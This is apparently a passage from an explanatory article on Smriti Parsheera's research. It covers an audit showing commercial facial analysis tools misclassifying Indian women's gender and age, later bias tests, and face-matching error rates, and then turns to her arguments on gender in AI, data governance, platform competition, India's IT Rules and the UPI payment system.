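The FaceX figure for women is the men's rate reported by Scroll.in plus the 9.12-point gap found in the audit. Scroll.in also reports average error rates across the four tools of about 0.5% for men and just over 7% for women. Face++ and FaceX account for most of the women's average, so Amazon and Microsoft can have misread only a few percent of women each. Still, every tool did worse on women than on men, by a statistically significant margin.

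Face++ misclassified 14.68% of the women as men, or about 517 of the 3,524 if it detected nearly all of them. It would still have classified more than 98% of all candidates correctly, because 89% of them were men and it made almost no mistakes on men. A vendor could truthfully quote that overall figure without revealing the error rate for women.

Although women make up a small share of the sample, there are 3,524 of them, so the margin of sampling error on the Face++ figure is only a little over one percentage point. A bigger problem is that women who stand for election may differ from Indian women in general in age and many other ways. The tools also misclassified all 14 third-gender candidates, because their only possible outputs were "male" and "female".

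The gender rates cover only the faces that a tool detected. If the roughly 1,000 faces that Microsoft's tool missed were also harder to classify, its gender results look better than they should.

Jain and Parsheera counted an age estimate as wrong if it differed from the declared age by more than a set margin. With a margin of two years either way, the tools were wrong 71% to 84% of the time. With a margin of ten years, they were wrong for 14.3% to 42.2% of candidates. All the tools tended to underestimate age, especially for older people.

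FaceX had the worst result with a ten-year margin of error, but the scoring put it at a disadvantage. It assigns people to fixed age bands, and the audit used the middle of the band as its guess. If a band ran from 40 to 65, a 65-year-old candidate would count as an error even though FaceX had chosen the right band. Old photographs may also explain some of the guesses that were too young. A later team that tested similar tools on cricketers chose not to score age because it could not tell when the pictures had been taken.

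These errors matter most when other decisions depend on the tools' results. Police looking for a missing woman might narrow a database to women before comparing faces. If Face++ had supplied the labels, about one woman in seven would be excluded before the search began. If the software fails to detect a person's face, that person cannot go on to any later check. According to Scroll.in, Jain warned in a conference talk that a 3% failure rate at vaccination centres could exclude millions of Indians. That assumes there is no working manual alternative, but Jain and Parsheera point out that manual alternatives to Aadhaar's biometric checks often failed in practice.

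Jain and Parsheera left caste out of the audit because wrong guesses about it could have created the appearance of bias or hidden it. They considered inferring caste from surnames, but the same surname can belong to several castes. They also considered using the constituencies reserved for disadvantaged castes and tribes, but this would have missed members of those groups who stood for election elsewhere.

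### Why fixing one group's errors did not fix another's

After *Gender Shades* was published, Face++ became much more accurate on the photographs used in that study. Raji and Buolamwini reported in 2019 that its error rate for women in that set was 2.5%. Its error rate for Black women had fallen from about 35% to 4%, according to Scroll.in. But in the 2021 audit, its error rate for Indian women was almost six times the 2.5% rate for women in the earlier set.

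A gender classifier learns from labelled photographs which features tend to go with which label. Adding photographs of African women will teach it to classify faces like theirs, but it may learn little about Indian women if they remain rare in the training data. Parsheera told Scroll.in that the companies had fixed the problem for one demographic and that "it's not an improvement universally". She added that this leaves civil society groups to keep finding narrow problems one by one.

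In an experiment on cricketers, Jaiswal, Ganai and colleagues retrained DeepFace, an open-source model, on just 16 photographs, of one man and one woman from each of eight countries (*Breaking the Global North Stereotype*, 2024). Its accuracy in classifying gender rose from 30% to about 89% for women from India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and the West Indies, but fell from 100% to 91% for men from the same places. The model had been misclassifying most of these women as men, and the new examples shifted its boundary between the two. A company can therefore reduce errors for one group with very few photographs, but it has to test the other groups again afterwards.

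Poor training data is a likely but unproven explanation for the Face++ result. The candidates' photographs also differed from the parliamentarians', and some were scans of paper prints. But Amazon's and Microsoft's error rates on the candidates were close to those in earlier studies, which suggests that the photographs alone did not cause the result. FaceX complicates the training-data explanation because it is an Indian company and should have had easier access to Indian faces. Jain had expected it to do better. He said that without access to the models he could not tell whether the bias came from the software or the data.

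Mistakes also vary between products. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) compared three gender classifiers on police-style photographs. Microsoft's classifier got the gender wrong in 440 images of African-American men, but only 169 of those images were misclassified by all three. An agency therefore can't assume that one product's audit results hold for another, even on the same faces.

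### Newer tests on Indian faces

Jain and Parsheera's figures describe the 2021 versions of the companies' products. Later tests have used other photographs, and the results depend heavily on which photographs are used.

*Two-Face* (Jaiswal, Duggirala and colleagues, 2021) tested the same three international tools on high-quality portraits of 142 people from New Delhi. Microsoft showed no gap in accuracy between men and women, Amazon showed a gap of 3.85 points and Face++ one of 19.23. The set is so small that misreading one more woman changes the accuracy rate for women by a point or more. The team then made the portraits look like scanned newspaper pictures. On these, Amazon was 58 points less accurate on men than on women, while Face++ was 63 points less accurate on women than on men. Microsoft's gap stayed under two points. A poor image can therefore reverse the direction of a tool's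 bias as well as make it larger, which is a warning for any agency that searches with old or copied photographs.

The 2024 cricket study gives a less comfortable picture of Amazon and Microsoft. It used 6,579 player photographs from a sports website, 2,153 of them of Indians. The table shows how often each tool classified gender correctly:

| Tool | Women, Global North | Women, Global South | Men, Global South |
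|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.4% | 82.1% | 98.8% |
| Microsoft | 96.3% | 88.4% | 98.9% |
| Face++ | 89.7% | 61.3% | 99.8% |

Only about half of the women in the Global South group (187 of 369) were Indian, so these error rates are not specific to Indian women. Jaiswal and colleagues also ran the tools on the New Delhi studio portraits, where Amazon got 98.6% right and Microsoft 100%, much better than either did on ordinary pictures of sportswomen. The researchers had cropped the cricketers' photographs to the face, which removes clues such as hair and clothing. But they did the same to the players from Australia, England, New Zealand and South Africa, so cropping cannot explain the whole difference between the two groups of women.

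Face++ did badly on Indian or mostly South Asian women in all three sets of photographs, so this 2021 finding is the best supported.

For the newest dataset, *IndicFairFace*, Mohsin, Khan and colleagues (2026) assembled 7,200 images, with 100 men and 100 women for each of India's 28 states and 8 union territories, and doubled the total by varying the colours. Where a state had too few pictures, they made more by flipping, rotating or cropping existing ones. They used the set to test models that match pictures to text. In searches for an "Indian person", these models favoured faces from a few states, including Rajasthan, Uttar Pradesh, Tamil Nadu and Gujarat. The study gives no error rates for commercial facial analysis, but anyone could use its images to check whether such tools do worse on faces from, say, the north-east. The labels cover only state and gender, so the images still can't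 be used to compare accuracy by caste.

Age estimation has probably improved since 2021. In May 2026, Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that one company had reduced its average error for East African men and women to less than 3.5 years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which evaluates face software from many companies, ran the test. Average error is not directly comparable with the ten-year failure rates in the Indian audit, and the software may be less accurate on Indian faces than on East African ones.

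### From reading faces to matching them

These gender and age figures don't measure how often police software will mistake one person for another. A tool can misread a woman's gender and still match two photographs of her correctly, or get her gender right and match her to a stranger. Jain and Parsheera are clear about this limit, and in *Cinderella’s shoe won’t fit Soundarya* (2023), a summary of their audit, they suggested that future work should include recognition systems, as well as caste, tribe, religion and skin tone.

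The audit probably understates how often the tools would make errors in the field, even on the functions it tested. Most of the candidates faced the camera in even light against a plain background, as the Indian government's standard for official photographs requires. *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas* (2022) found that commercial systems made more errors on photographs of people who were older, darker-skinned or dimly lit.

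The best public evidence on face matching comes from NIST. Its 2019 study used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and reported false matches by region of birth, including South Asia. NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, whose false-match results date from March 2025, sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 in every 100,000 pairs of different people overall. It then compares different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth to measure how much that rate varies between groups. NIST attributes false matches mainly to real similarity between faces and finds them even in pristine images, so better cameras would not remove them.

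A false match rate of three in 100,000 is low for checking one traveller against one passport, but it would produce about 300 false matches per search if police compared a face with the 10 million images first planned for the national system. Large searches need a much stricter threshold, which makes the software miss more of the people it should find. Any accuracy figure for Indian police would have to come from testing the product they bought, at the threshold they use and on their own images.

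The available Indian figures are crude. In 2018 the Delhi Police told the High Court that the software they used to trace missing children was 2% accurate, and the central government later admitted that the software had matched missing boys with girls. The 2% is hard to interpret because no software can find a child whose photograph is not in the database, but it does show that the good results on posed portraits revealed little about how the system performed in use.

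Welfare schemes face the opposite error, when software fails to recognise someone it should. In July 2025 the government introduced face matching in Poshan Tracker, the app for a food programme that serves about 47 million pregnant women, nursing mothers and young children. Global Voices' *India’s race to adopt AI sparks a deeper question* (2026) reports that almost half of those entitled to food had not received it by the end of the year, and attributes this to the software's failure to match faces to years-old Aadhaar photographs. That explanation is probably too simple, because network failures, missing phones and supply problems can also stop food from arriving. To separate these causes, the government would have to publish how many people tried the face check, how many failed it and how many of those still got food.

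## How does Parsheera think AI, platforms and data markets should be governed?

Three years before the facial analysis audit measured errors in four products, Parsheera asked how such errors come about. In *A Gendered Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, a conference paper for the International Telecommunication Union, Parsheera (2018) asks who makes AI, which problems they choose and how they pursue them. She uses gender as her example but thinks the argument also applies to race, class, religion and nationality. In her work on online markets, from 2017 onwards, she asks a related question about who controls platforms, payments and data.

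### Who decides what AI is for

Some researchers define AI as "what AI researchers do". Parsheera points out that this gives AI researchers great power to decide what counts as intelligence. She uses chess as an example. In 1950 Alan Turing suggested starting either by teaching a machine an abstract activity such as chess, or by giving it sense organs and teaching it like a child. Early researchers favoured chess and proving theorems. The feminist philosopher Alison Adam thinks this was because most of them were mathematicians who took their own talents as the measure of intelligence. Parsheera sees no malice in this, but thinks a group that included some women might have chosen other tests.

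Nobody can check that claim, and Turing's second suggestion shows that men in the field could imagine an alternative. The argument is stronger when applied to research funding. Companies fund much AI research and follow the market, so tools for the health of rural Indian women may attract neither money nor data. Hiring more women would not be enough to change this, as Parsheera acknowledges, because the same funders would still choose the problems.

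Parsheera reports that women made up less than 29% of scientific researchers worldwide and about 14.3% in India, but 32% of India's computer science doctoral graduates in 2016. She expects that few of these women went into applied research, since most graduates of both sexes went into teaching. That would reduce the number of women in laboratories, but it would reduce their share only if women chose teaching more often than men did, and she gives no figures on that.

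The evidence on data is stronger. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar contexts. Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2016 that embeddings trained on Google News linked "computer science" more closely with men's names than with women's. If two researchers' web pages differed only in the names John and Mary, a search engine using the embedding would rank John's higher. Models can also exaggerate a bias, as when women appeared in cooking scenes 33% more often than men in one set of images and a captioning model trained on them raised the disparity to 68%.

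Parsheera's conference slides include a test of Google Translate. She translated "She is an engineer" into Finnish, which has a single word for "he" and "she", and then back into English. The result was "He is an engineer", while a sentence about a male nurse came back describing a woman.

### Three steps and what they would take

Parsheera first wants publicly developed standards that include "fairness by design", an idea she takes from Abbasi and colleagues. Data scientists would work with social scientists and look for bias in the people who label the data. They would count fairness as part of a program's performance, collect enough examples of each group to measure that fairness, and use techniques that reduce bias. She hopes for global minimum standards that each region would apply to its own conditions.

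Parsheera herself recognised the main weakness, which is that without strict enforcement, companies will interpret any guideline flexibly and do too little to make their products fair. The standard also has to specify how to measure fairness. The Face++ results in Jain and Parsheera's audit show that a product can pass a test of overall accuracy but fail one that scores women separately. Someone must choose which test to use and have enough access to the product to run it.

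The second step is research on tools that put ethical principles into practice, such as methods for testing and correcting models. Parsheera wants developers to release these tools openly, because a tool that one laboratory builds benefits everyone in the field. That shared benefit is a good reason for public funding, but it does less to get the tools used, since a company has little reason to look for faults that its customers never ask about.

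Parsheera calls the third step, reducing gender distortions in the datasets themselves, perhaps the most challenging. For language, she mentions replacing gendered words with neutral ones or adding feminine forms. A ministry could make these changes in its own forms and manuals, but nobody can rewrite decades of newspapers. Changing the training text could also make it less accurate, for example if most engineers in it are men because most engineers are men. A translation service can avoid the problem more simply by offering both "he" and "she".

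### The Indian government's case

In separate 2018 documents, NITI Aayog and a government task force on AI called for ethical standards, including audits for human bias. Parsheera welcomed such standards but found both documents "conspicuously silent" on gender in AI education and research. Her criticism is fairly narrow, since the government had accepted the need for the audits she wanted.

The government's main argument has been economic. Jiang (2026), in *Greater BRICS AI Cooperation from a Global South Perspective*, notes that NITI Aayog's 2018 national strategy stressed what AI could do for development. NITI Aayog set out principles and ways to apply them in its 2021 *Responsible AI* papers, and published its DigiYatra case study in 2022. The national guidelines of November 2025 rely mostly on existing laws and voluntary measures, and leave a separate AI statute for later. The government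 also trains the officials who will design and run AI systems, and Ojha (2026), in *AI Governance in India*, describes this training as central to its digital programme.

There is a reasonable case for this. A country that is still building its AI industry may not want to fix rules for products that change every few months, and existing laws on fraud or discrimination apply whether or not a computer is involved. But voluntary measures can be interpreted flexibly, as Parsheera worried in 2018, and most of the existing law on personal data is not yet in force.

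India also wants more say in international rules. From 16 to 20 February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit, the fourth in a series that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 and the first in the Global South, according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate and Internet Freedom Foundation's *AI Governance at the Edge of Democratic Backsliding* (2026). One session discussed how developing countries could act together to shape safety standards and avoid remaining "rule-takers", according to Digital India's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026). Parsheera's 2018 paper also called for research agendas rooted in each society. Her argument raises the further question of whose interests within India the government represents, which standards between states do not settle.

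Jai Vipra, a CyberBRICS fellow like Parsheera, makes a different criticism in *Towards AI sovereignty* (2025). Vipra credits India with progress on computing capacity, connectivity and the basics of data protection, but finds that its AI policy lacks strategic coherence.

### Who owns a community's data?

NITI Aayog also complained in its AI strategy that a few technology firms held most of the data, and it recommended open sharing, according to the Singapore research institute ISAS (2020). In September 2019 the information technology ministry appointed a committee under Kris Gopalakrishnan, a co-founder of the software company Infosys, to work out how to share data. The committee dealt with non-personal data, which do not identify any individual.

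The ministry's memo was mainly about "community data", which could include anonymous data, e-commerce data and the data used to train AI, The Quint reported. The ministry called access to such data critical for economic advantage. The committee, which reported in July 2020, wanted regulation both to release the value of the data and to prevent harm from their use, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Expert Committee Report on Non-Personal Data Governance Framework*.

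A community cannot request data itself, so the committee proposed that a trustee, either a government body or a non-profit organisation, do so on its behalf. But several groups with conflicting interests could each claim to be the community. For example, drivers for a taxi app in Bengaluru might want its trip records to check their pay, residents might want them to argue for less traffic on their street, and the city might want them to plan buses. If a government department is the trustee, the state would be requesting data on the public's behalf that it also wants for itself.

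Misra and Srinivasan called community data an "attractive, but impractical idea" and asked for a better definition of communities and of the basis for their rights. Nigam's *Exploring community data rights over non-personal data* replied to such critics that the committee's poor draft was no reason to give up the concept. Nigam found gaps in the report's concepts but also a clear aim, that private technology companies should not hold most of the economic value of such data.

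Parsheera joined this debate through *Comments on the Report by the Committee of Experts* (Bailey, Parsheera and Sane, 2021), a joint submission to the ministry in September 2020. The first of the report's proposals it lists is a law that would let the state obtain non-personal data for public purposes. Ten days earlier, her co-authors Sane and Bailey (2020) had argued in The Hindu that the government should move in small steps, starting with its own handling of citizens' data. They said this would build trust and give officials some experience before they regulated everyone else. Parsheera did not co-write the article, but she had made a similar demand of the state in the data protection debate.

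The committee revised its report in December 2020, but no general law on non-personal data followed. According to Chambers and Partners, the abandoned 2019 data protection bill had contained a clause on such data. Mishra and Agarwal (2026) find in *The emerging framework for non-personal data protection in India* that the government is using a range of other policy instruments instead.

### Discounts, data and market power

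Parsheera had considered a narrower remedy for concentrated markets three years before the committee reported. *Competition Issues in India's Online Economy* (Parsheera, Shah and Bose, 2017) begins with network effects, where a service becomes more useful as more people join it. A messaging app, for example, is little use to someone whose friends aren't on it. On a taxi app, more drivers mean shorter waits for passengers and more passengers mean more work for drivers, so each group attracts the other. Data can add to the advantage, because a search engine that learns from its users improves as it gains more of them.

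Under a rough rule called Metcalfe's law, a network's value is proportional to the square of its number of users, so doubling the users would quadruple the value. Economists dispute the exact figure, but a firm that gets ahead early may stay ahead, which gives firms an incentive to attract users with discounts. By one estimate, Uber and its Indian rival Ola had together spent about 130 billion rupees in India in two years. Parsheera and her co-authors worried that the firm with the most capital would win, even if another offered better service.

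Cheap rides are good for passengers while they last, so Parsheera and her co-authors wanted the Competition Commission of India, where she once worked, to ask whether a firm could later raise its prices enough to recover its losses. American courts require proof that such "recoupment" is possible before they condemn a price as predatory, while European courts do not. The test distinguishes an introductory offer from an attempt to gain a monopoly by selling at a loss. It also protects well-funded newcomers from complaints based only on their wealth. In a case about the National Stock Exchange, the Commission had called a price of zero unfair largely because the exchange was much bigger than its rival, and the co-authors thought that reasoning dangerous for innovation.

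The test is hard to apply, since the Commission must predict future prices and may act too late if it waits for proof. For example, Uber reportedly raised its Delhi fares by 10 to 15% in January 2017. The co-authors say this could be the start of recoupment or a response to the pending competition cases. It could also just mean that fares were moving closer to cost. To show recoupment, the Commission would need evidence that fares had risen well above cost and that new firms could not enter and undercut them.

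The Commission must find that a firm is dominant before it examines the firm's prices, and its decisions on dominance were inconsistent. It treated app-based and other radio taxis as a separate market in Delhi and Bengaluru, but in Kolkata it included ordinary yellow taxis in the same market. It dismissed complaints against Uber in Delhi and Kolkata partly because the market reports were unreliable, although it had the power to demand the figures from Uber and Ola. Parsheera and colleagues wanted the Commission to consider funding, discounts and network effects as well as market share.

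Even then, Indian law punishes only firms that are already dominant, so two firms that are outspending everyone else may each point to the other as proof of competition. American law also covers attempts to monopolise. The co-authors considered letting the Commission act against such attempts but left the question open, because an older Indian law had discouraged firms from growing.

Parsheera and colleagues were also among those who examined the companies' investors. The fund Tiger Global held stakes in both Uber and Ola. An owner of two rivals gains little when one cuts prices to take customers from the other, and a study of American airlines found that common ownership raised fares by 3 to 11%. They said the Commission would need evidence that investors had used their position to bring about an agreement between the firms, and did not want guilt presumed from common ownership alone.

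Their other remedies apply after a complaint. The Commission could make a dominant firm that abuses its position connect with its rivals for a fair fee, for example by letting users of one payment wallet pay users of another. This is much narrower than a general duty to share data, because it depends on a finding of abuse. Firms should also be able to settle by changing their conduct, since online markets change faster than cases end. When the Commission investigates a case in full, it should keep to strict time limits.

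Parliament added settlements and commitments to the Competition Act in 2023, but broader reform has been slower. Three official committees have reported on competition since 2019, according to Carnegie India's *Assessing the Need for a New Draft Digital Competition Bill* (2025), which Google and Amazon partly funded. The draft Digital Competition Bill would place duties on the largest digital firms without waiting for proof of abuse. *Big Tech Lobbying in India*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group critical of corporate power, blames lobbying by American technology companies for stalling the bill.

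### Rules for what platforms carry

The government moved faster to regulate what people post online. The IT Rules of 2021 require social media companies above a certain size to appoint compliance staff, use technology to look for some kinds of content and, under certain conditions, identify the first person to send a message, as PRS Legislative Research's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* explains. The government wanted to hold platforms accountable for misuse and give users a proper way to complain.

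Tracing is hard to limit to suspects. A company running an encrypted service cannot read messages and does not know in advance which ones the police will ask about, so it would have to keep some way of tracing every message, including those of people who have done nothing wrong.

The Rules also raise a question of legal authority, because the ministry issued them under the Information Technology Act of 2000 and cannot use rules to take powers that Parliament did not give it. The Centre for Internet and Society points out that a 2018 draft covered only intermediaries, the companies that carry other people's content. The final version added publishers of online news. Within days, a state government run by the ruling party used the Rules to send a legal notice to a critical news site, according to EFF, an American digital rights group. The state withdrew the notice almost at once after a public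 outcry.

### When the state builds the platform

India has also tried to weaken large platforms by building shared systems that many firms can use. The best known is the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets a customer of one bank using Google Pay send money instantly to a customer of another bank using Paytm. This is very close to the interoperability that Parsheera and colleagues wanted for payments in 2017. A newer network, the Open Network for Digital Commerce, is meant to do the same for online shopping.

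Parsheera credits UPI for its growth and for letting payment apps compete. But in *India's Policy Responses to Big Tech* (2022), she warned that such systems could become "alt big tech", with a dominance of their own. In a 2024 article for the University of Pennsylvania's Center for the Advanced Study of India (CASI), she explains how this could happen with UPI. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company owned by banks and payment firms, runs UPI. It sets the technical standards, decides how fast a new app may grow and owns the RuPay card network, which it has connected to UPI. Although apps compete with one another, they cannot leave for a rival system.

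An official group had foreseen the problem in 2011. It expected such systems to be natural monopolies and saw a role for competing operators that worked with one another. In 2019 the Reserve Bank of India set out to license one or more competitors to NPCI, but five years later it had licensed none. The bank said no applicant had been innovative enough. Parsheera notes that other commentators suspected the reasons were resistance from NPCI and fear of big technology firms entering payments.

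A second network might not serve users better, since splitting users between two networks could weaken the network effects that make UPI useful. Parsheera wants NPCI to be accountable whether or not a second network exists. NPCI is outside the Right to Information Act, so citizens cannot use that law to ask how it makes decisions. She does not object to private ownership itself, but wants regulators to judge NPCI's deals with firms such as Google as they would judge a big technology company's deals.

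Systems that the government owns directly, such as Aadhaar and the new digital health IDs, raise a different problem because a family that depends on subsidised food cannot refuse them as easily as a customer can delete a shopping app. Officials have denied welfare benefits to people without Aadhaar, and village officers and health workers have pressed people to enrol for the health IDs.

Parsheera was a fellow at CyberBRICS, a project that compares the digital policies of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Its first book mapped the five countries' cybersecurity rules. Most of her work listed on the project's *India* page is about India alone, including net neutrality, the Covid-19 tracing app and differences between Indian states. As a fellow, she also compared payment systems in India and Brazil in a session that presented both countries' standardised interfaces as highly successful.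 Brazil's central bank runs its system, Pix, while banks and payment firms own the operator of India's system.
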